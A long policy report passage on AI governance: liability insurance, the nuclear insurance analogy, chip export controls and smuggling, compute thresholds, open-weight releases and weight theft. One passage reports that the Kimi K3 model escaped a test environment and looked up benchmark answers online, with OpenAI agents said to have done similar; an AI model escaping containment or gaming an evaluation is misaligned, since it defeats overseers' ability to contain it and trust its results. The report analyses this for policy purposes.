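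Insurance also makes companies less careful because someone else pays for accidents, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. He expects that to happen when a specialist insurer covers a few large companies against catastrophes, since one bad claim could ruin the insurer and each inspection protects a lot of money. His evidence fits this pattern. Insurance appears to have reduced large spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made companies more careless about frequent, minor pollution. Insurers also struggle to reduce harms that appear decades later. Many asbestos claims arrived long after companies had bought their policies, too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour.

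A company that expects a government rescue has less reason to care what its insurer thinks. Trout sees the conditions for this developing in AI, because a catastrophe could force the government to respond and both American parties increasingly regard the industry as vital to national security. The help could be a bailout, but it could also be emergency services, cheap loans or new contracts. However, a disaster could also turn the public against the industry, as happened with nuclear power, and a company that expects to be shut down afterwards has more reason to be careful.

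Insurance also depends on the liability rules, because a developer that owes its victims no compensation has no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian advisory group that insurance probably won't work without liability.

### What insurers can observe

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers will mostly fail as AI regulators, because they have already failed with cyberattacks. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many premiums.

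Insurers also couldn't tell which customers were careful. They relied on long questionnaires, which missed details such as whether a company had set up its encryption properly. If an insurer asked for more, customers could go to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security saved little. In the start-up example, the premium would stay at $50 million even if the company halved its risk.

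Schwarcz and Wolff's most damaging point is that insurers found a cheaper way to reduce claims, by bringing in lawyers early to keep information about an attack out of later lawsuits. This didn't make attacks less likely. The lawyers sometimes didn't want anyone to record or share which safeguards had been in place, so insurers couldn't always learn which ones worked.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable, crediting worried insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout replies that an insurer can demand a specific safeguard even if it can't measure a customer's overall risk. He adds that crude premiums based on size at least make companies pay more as they deploy more AI, and he favours strict liability because it leaves less room for legal dispute.

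Schwarcz and Wolff have the better evidence on ordinary business insurance, where thousands of customers can shop around. Their case is weaker for a compulsory policy covering five frontier developers, because a single insurer could insist on seeing everything. Even with complete access, the insurer would have to work out which safeguards prevent a catastrophe, which nobody knows yet. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer that governments require companies to report incidents, which would also help insurers.

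### The nuclear comparison

American nuclear power is the most developed example of a government creating insurance for a catastrophe. In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because insurers wouldn't offer enough cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, directed claims to them, and capped the total liability. Insurers formed a pool that provided $60 million of cover, and the government promised another $500 million. In 1975, Congress added a layer of cover that every operator has to contribute to after a serious accident at any plant.

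The insurers did act as regulators. Their pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums for worse ones. The insurers were also good at estimating a risk with almost no history. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events that found the insurers' estimate was closer.

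Nuclear plant operators already stood to pay for each other's accidents before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but this didn't prevent it. They set up a serious system for inspecting each other only afterwards. That system worked well, partly because a mutual insurer owned by the operators tied its premiums to the inspections. A government regulator that could take away a plant's licence also backed the system.

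A July 2026 report by insurers, brokers and researchers, some of them from Anthropic and OpenAI, sketched an AI version. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes it as three layers that would pay in turn, starting with about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, and then the government. The table is based on an assumed fund of $20 billion.

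| Harm | Private cover pays | Industry fund pays | Left for the government or the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | 99.8% |

The fund could also weaken Halden's own incentive to prevent accidents. If five developers contribute equally and the law shields Halden from further claims, as Price-Anderson does for reactor operators, a $10 billion accident would cost Halden $1.9 billion instead of the full $10 billion it would pay without the scheme. Each of its four rivals would also owe $1.9 billion, which gives them a reason to care about Halden's safety. That helps only if they inspect Halden before an accident, which the reactor operators failed to do.

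To avoid repeating that delay, Trout would require a few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes, and would forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Insurers would probably refuse to offer that much, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to impose an insurance pool if they didn't. The main attraction is that competitors would have to pay for shared inspections and research in advance.

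CSIS points out that the United States has about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one regulator, and that an accident causes one local loss. A fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. This is a strong objection to copying Price-Anderson for all AI harms. It matters less for Trout's narrower plan, because an escape from a frontier developer's laboratory starts in one place, at a well-known company.

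### What insurers and legislators have done

In 2025 and 2026, insurers mostly moved away from covering AI. Standard policy wording that excludes claims over generative AI became available in January 2026, and more than 60 American insurers applied to use AI exclusions. By April, state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. W.R. Berkley's version excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was used. Approval doesn't mean that an insurer will use the exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to.

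Some specialist insurers do cover AI failures. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for failures such as AI systems making things up, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million to customers who pass regular outside tests. These policies are examples of insurance as regulation, but they are aimed at businesses using AI and are far too small for a catastrophe. Ordinary business policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure.

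Frontier developers can't buy much insurance for AI risks. CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated. They expect a market to develop as it did for cyberattacks, though that market took about twenty years.

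Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Such a cap doesn't bind outsiders like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed as of CSIS's August account.

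Legislators have done little to make developers pay more. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It makes companies strictly liable for defective products, but victims still have to prove the defect. CSIS expects few successful claims because the old directive led to few.

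Several American states are considering reducing liability for companies that pass an inspection. Connecticut's law of June 2026 will license up to five private organizations to check AI systems from July 2027, and passing will count in a company's favour in court. A bill in Ohio would go further by having courts presume that a company that passed isn't liable for the kind of harm the inspectors checked for, unless the victim has clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as lying to the inspectors.

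CSIS supports this approach, but Fathom, the non-profit that developed it, funded the CSIS paper. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Licensing the inspectors may not be enough to keep them honest, since Gujarat's certified pollution auditors often filed false readings. If the inspectors wrongly passed Halden's security, Ohio's presumption would make it harder for victims to recover even the $500 billion that Halden could pay.

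## Controlling chips and cloud computing to reach developers outside the rules

A laboratory that is hidden or protected by a foreign government can ignore fines, audits and insurance requirements, but it still needs large numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model.

Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100s running for 100 days. This assumes that each H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that the training run uses 40 percent of that capacity. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost more than $700 million. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a run two thousand times larger, which he thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100s and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. A developer would find it much harder to hide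 a data center that size than to hide a skipped safety test.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three companies. A government with influence over any of these companies can limit supply to everyone further down the chain. The United States has the most influence, because it claims authority over foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

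After leaving the factory, the chips go to server makers, then to distributors, shippers and data centres, and each sale makes them harder to track. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that chips probably leaked from his "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

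A few companies nevertheless own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Since 2022, 72 percent of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. American officials could therefore inspect most of the world's AI compute without help from any other country.

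| Tool | What it does | Main weakness | Status in the US, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Stops a sale before the chip leaves | Buyers use front companies | In force, but with looser limits on China than in 2025 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Identify who is renting chips | Shell companies and providers abroad | General rule proposed in 2024. A November 2026 rule covers some foreign data centres |
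| Reports of large training runs | Tell officials who is training what | Developers can split a run | Federal duty ended in January 2025 |
| Chip registry | Records who holds each chip | Owners can show inspectors fakes | Proposal |
| Location verification | Shows roughly where a chip is | A chip can stay offline | In a bill close to passing |

### Licences and rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has required licences to sell advanced chips to China since October 2022. The rules define advanced chips by performance, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, by the time BIS restricted them too in April 2025.

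The government lifted that restriction in July 2025, and in December it announced that it would approve sales of the stronger H200. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. A year later, officials were still deciding on H200 sales case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Congress may soon narrow their discretion. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The House included it in its final version of the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers location checks, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) said on 9 December that Congress was on track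 to pass the three measures within days. Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort to remove a similar measure from the previous year's bill.

A licence controls where a chip goes, but a developer can use a chip without owning it or being near it. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Most customers can avoid the trip by renting chips over the internet. Epoch AI noted that, as of April 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips abroad if they were not on a sanctions list and didn't use the chips for a forbidden purpose.

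BIS moved to close part of this gap with an interim final rule on 16 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, describes new controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that give customers remote access. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang's links to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US prosecutors were investigating for smuggling.

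Controls on remote access depend on cloud providers knowing their customers. Before renting out thousands of chips, a provider could identify the customer and its owners, as banks must, and ask what the chips are for. It could then watch for jobs large enough to be a frontier training run and cut off customers who lied. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. Such checks cost little compared with the chips, and a provider can stop a job while it is running, whereas a government can't easily retrieve an exported chip. But the checks work only if the provider is honest, and Megaspeed was itself a cloud provider.

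Developers could also report large training runs to the government. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield had hoped to build on the order by having data centres regularly report their usage. An auditor would check these reports by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing.

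### Counting chips and locating them

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record each change of owner. Inspectors could then check whether a data centre still has its registered chips by asking to see a random sample. Suppose a data centre has secretly sold 500 of its 10,000 registered chips. If inspectors ask to see 50 chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

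Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may not all have gone to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A registry would have exposed the gap sooner and required Megaspeed to explain it.

Inspectors also need to know that they are looking at the right machine. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports on an indictment that the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2026. Prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left for China. A replica would fail an inspection that required the chip to respond using a secret key that only the genuine chip holds.

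Location verification relies on the same kind of key. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes, as TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* explains. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip in southern Malaysia could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but they can't make it look closer because they can't speed up the signal.

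The method is accurate enough to tell one country from another in most cases. It works poorly near borders. A server in Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 kilometres from China, and ordinary network delays can be larger than the delay that distance adds. Smugglers could also extract the key from a chip, though that requires skill and might destroy the chip. Their simplest option is to keep the chips off the internet. Officials would know from the missing replies that something was wrong, but the chips would still work.

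The Chip Security Act doesn't go far enough to change that. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections, statements by the company or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's own statement is by far the weakest of the three. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft also leaves out consumer hardware, doesn't require a kill switch, and postpones more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who once designed chips, plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

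In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, points to working prototypes on H100s. It also objects that the industry wants proof on a global scale before any deployment, which is impossible without deploying the technology. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool in December 2025 that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether smugglers can defeat the checks.

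Some cheaper measures change how chips are sold and shipped rather than the chips themselves. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors, allow only approved shippers to carry advanced chips, and replace paper shipping documents with digital ones that are harder to forge. These measures would make small-scale smuggling harder, but would do less to stop a dishonest company that had been certified.

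### How many chips get through

Every estimate of chip smuggling depends on guesses about undetected shipments. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first counted the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported by the end of 2025, which involved chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. It lowered this number to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method, which multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sold, gave a median of 700,000.

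| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the estimates are not all independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on the estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's second method also follows CNAS. Epoch AI's first method depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. With 100,000 detected chips, the total smuggled would be 125,000 if 80 percent were detected and a million if 10 percent were.

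Trade statistics offer a separate way to estimate chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The research group C4ADS (2026) examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the smuggling. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but told senators in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening.

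Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100s would be about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 but only 3 percent of the world's, roughly what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time. By the earlier calculation, that many chips could support more than twenty training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. The controls have therefore not kept frontier-scale compute out of China, though they have probably made it scarcer and more expensive. But the smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, some of whom ordered 200 or 300 at a time, so a single secret project would have had access to far fewer.

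A fixed stock of smuggled chips also matters less over time as more chips are produced. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

Two of the twelve cases on Epoch AI's list, those involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the compute. If the list is even roughly representative, BIS would gain more by watching a few big intermediaries than by pursuing small-scale smugglers, though large schemes may be overrepresented because they attract more attention.

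### Prosecutions and fines

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company. Earlier in 2026, prosecutors charged its cofounder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others over a scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI notes that the servers explicitly described in the indictment as reaching China, during April and May 2025, were worth only $510 million. The December indictment added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman accused of financing purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military. Liaw is awaiting trial, and prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part.

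Smaller smuggling cases were similar. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, found shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025. In the case against the company Hao Global, the plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100 chips probably reached China.

Established suppliers of chipmaking technology have received the biggest fines. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling chip-design software to a Chinese military university. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over machines that went to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that penalties before the Trump administration were "anemic" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* agrees that fines are rising but notes that the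 government has cut back on training companies to comply.

Even the maximum fine may be too small to deter smugglers. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, a gain of $53 million. For a deal this size, the law caps civil fines at twice the value of the transaction, which is $206 million at the higher price. If officials detected a quarter of such deals and imposed the maximum fine every time, the expected penalty would be $51.5 million, slightly less than the gain. Prison terms of up to 20 years add a strong deterrent for anyone American police can arrest. But selling the chips inside China is legal under Chinese law, so a dealer who stays there has little to fear.

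### The agency that enforces the controls

BIS has few people to enforce the chip controls, and it also enforces export controls on goods ranging from aircraft parts to machine tools. The congressional watchdog GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, and that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. According to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*, its 2026 budget was $235 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

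Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the agency asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more enforcement agents. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is plausible for cases like Applied Materials, where a single fine exceeded the agency's annual budget. But relying on fines also gives agents a reason to pursue companies that can pay them instead of smugglers who can't.

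More money won't help if the agency doesn't want to enforce the rules. International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026) reported that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get around export restrictions. The Commerce Department denies the accusation.

### Why compute thresholds leak

Customer checks and training reports need a threshold, or officials would drown in reports about harmless projects. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If a capability needs C operations today, the threshold is T, and the compute needed halves every year, the threshold stops catching it after

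log₂(C/T) years.

Suppose a model that can help an amateur make a pandemic virus takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, eight times California's threshold. The table's third column shows how many H100s it would take to train it in 100 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Does a threshold of 10²⁶ catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 231,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 58,000 | Yes |
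| 3 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | Only just |
| 4 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 14,500 | No |
| 7 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 | No |
| 10 | 8 × 10²³ | 230 | No |

The threshold fails after three years, or after two if the compute needed halves every eight months. After ten years, a developer could train the model on the chips from a single order of the size that dealers in China were already filling in 2024. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much by then, because officials would have to track every buyer of a few hundred chips. This is the "enforcement breaking point" that Koopmanschap and Barten look for.

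Small developers also get more compute each year. Suppose a laboratory can afford 10²⁴ operations today, and that amount grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in computing power of new AI chips sold worldwide. The ratio of the compute it needs to the compute it has then falls fivefold every year. The laboratory can train the dangerous model after a little over four years, using about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, without ever crossing the threshold.

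Legislators can lower the threshold as methods improve. Cutting it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would add another 3.3 years in this example. By the May 2026 tally of known models, it would also have raised the number covered from three to about eighteen, which is still manageable. Each further tenfold cut would add the same time but cover more developers whose models are harmless.

A developer can also hide a large run by dividing it. If Halden spreads a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations evenly over ten cloud providers, each sees only 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the reporting level. The law still covers Halden, but none of the providers has anything to report. Splitting slows training because the sites must keep exchanging results, though researchers have found ways to reduce this communication. Officials could counter splitting by collecting reports at a lower level and adding up jobs that belong to the same owner,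 but this again depends on knowing customers' true identities.

A model can also become more capable after its main training run. California's law counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions. Giving a model more time to reason, better tools or many copies of itself to work with can make it more capable without adding to the total that the law counts. Developers who start from a downloaded model, or train on the outputs of a stronger one, can avoid most of the training compute.

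### Surveillance, allies and rival chips

Critics worry that controls on computing could become a means of surveillance. A cloud provider that checks its customers learns about their business, and a government could use those records against political opponents or pass trade secrets to favoured companies. A location feature could give hackers a way in, and foreign buyers may suspect that it hides a deliberate backdoor. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, but Nvidia denied building any. The draft Chip Security Act would address these concerns by forbidding features that weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. Knowing which country a chip is in also reveals far less than knowing what it is computing. The risk of abuse is greater if chips need a licence to keep running, since whoever issues the licences could shut off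 the chips in a foreign hospital or power company as well as a smuggler's.

Chip controls also affect many people who pose no danger. Curl and Rozenshtein say that tools for acting early in the supply chain are generally less targeted. A chip sale happens before anyone knows what the buyer will train. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world, including allies such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Location checks would burden allies less than such limits, because a country that could show where its chips were would have a better claim to buy more.

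The objection with the largest long-term consequences is that controls encourage other countries to build their own chips. If China's developers can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the revenue to develop better chips, and the United States could lose both the market and its influence. IFP, a Washington think tank, says American policymakers may see this as a reason to sell China stronger chips. But it also notes that Chinese regulators banned purchases of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, apparently to promote domestic alternatives. China was trying to replace Nvidia's chips even when it could buy them, so American sales would probably not have removed its incentive to build its own.

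Huawei is also far behind. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign supplies of high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's main bottleneck. Its best chip has about half the performance of an H100, and Epoch AI expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. These forecasts assume that the controls on memory and chipmaking machines hold, but Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC show that these controls leak too.

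## Models that have been released, copied or stolen

Chip controls make it harder to train a frontier model, but someone who gets hold of a finished model can skip the training. A trained model is a file of numbers called *weights* or parameters, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Eighteen H100 chips have enough memory to hold them, and three servers with eight chips each would also have room for the memory the model uses as it runs. At $25,000 per chip, those 24 chips cost $600,000. A training run at California's threshold needs about 29,000 chips, so a system for spotting frontier training would not detect someone running K3.

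If a regulator orders Halden to withdraw a model that runs only on Halden's servers, nobody outside the company can use it any more. If Halden has published the weights, the same order leaves every downloaded copy working. Halden can't fix a flaw in those copies or cut off a user who is planning an attack. Users can also remove the safeguards that Halden built in.

A downloaded model may misbehave without anyone noticing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and looked up the answers to a benchmark online. OpenAI had records to search after its agents did something similar, but when a stranger runs a downloaded model, only the stranger has the records.

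Hardware still limits the scale of misuse. Someone who wants thousands of agents working at once needs far more than three servers, so controls on chips and cloud computing remain useful after a model's weights have been released or stolen.

### How far open models trail

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models depend on what they measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and, for each open-weight model, found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking, first in July and again in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by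 Epoch AI.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days on 3 December |
| Mozilla | Long tasks | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
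| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months (level with a closed model from June) |

All of these figures understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are, because they have unreleased models. The lag in hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had shrunk to 4 to 7 months by July 2026. AISI thinks it has stayed about the same since then.

Even if the lag stays constant, outsiders get increasingly dangerous models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, poorly defended company network. By July, Kimi K3 had completed it too, but in only one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had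 no defenders, so real companies should be harder to attack. But an attacker can try many companies, and a tool that works one time in ten would break into about five out of fifty.

### What a developer can do before release

Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to attackers before publishing it. The company found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier reports that Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises and is rewarded for success. The company removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and published the weights on 4 November.

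Moonshot also tested a version trained without these cuts. On the company's own test of attacking real software, that version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81 percent for the released model and 33.3 percent for K3. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. AISI found that the released model matches Claude Mythos 5, which confirms that much of the ability survived.

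It's hard to remove hacking skills from a model that is supposed to write good software, because hacking and programming both depend on understanding how programs fail. Other dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate from useful knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted extensive efforts to teach them the missing material, though they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. This makes filtering more promising than training models to refuse for open-weight models, at least in biology.

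Moonshot argued that an open model should not advance what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro stayed behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Staying behind closed models is a reasonable standard for one company, but if every open-weight developer follows it, each dangerous ability still becomes available to everyone a few months after it appears. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because of the model's hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and like Moonshot it acted voluntarily.

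A law could require such testing, or forbid developers to publish the weights of models that fail. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. By Raschka's measure, an American ban would have achieved little. It would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but Moonshot would still have published K3.1 Pro, which was about three months ahead. The US government could also order American websites to remove Chinese models, which would deter casual users but not anyone determined to find a copy.

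A ban on open weights would also prevent beneficial uses. Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patient records to another company, and let researchers study safety problems that a closed developer might prefer to keep quiet. These benefits are a good reason to test each model and restrict only those that would add substantially to what attackers can already do.

### Theft

Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. Someone posted the weights online about a week later, and they kept spreading despite Meta's takedown requests. Meta had already sent LLaMA to many outsiders, whereas a frontier developer keeps its best weights on servers it controls and can do much more to protect them.

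The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect them against theft, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Whether these requirements are enough depends on who is trying to steal the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues for the research institute RAND, ranks attackers by their resources, from a hobbyist with up to $1,000 and a few days to a state that assigns a thousand experts and up to $1 billion to a single operation.

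| Thief | What good security can achieve | Can the law reach the thief? |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur hacker | Stops almost every attempt | Usually, once police identify the person |
| Criminal group | Stops most attempts and makes the rest expensive | Rarely, if it operates from a country that tolerates it |
| Employee | Limits what one person can copy and records who did it | Yes, unless the person leaves the country first |
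| Leading intelligence service | Slows the theft and may reveal it | No |

Nevo and colleagues concluded that no developer could yet stop the most determined state operations, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies. Protection against criminals is more realistic, and important because a criminal group is more likely than a state to sell or publish what it steals. A state would probably keep the model secret so that its rivals don't get it too. That secrecy limits the model's spread, but defenders may not know anyone has it.

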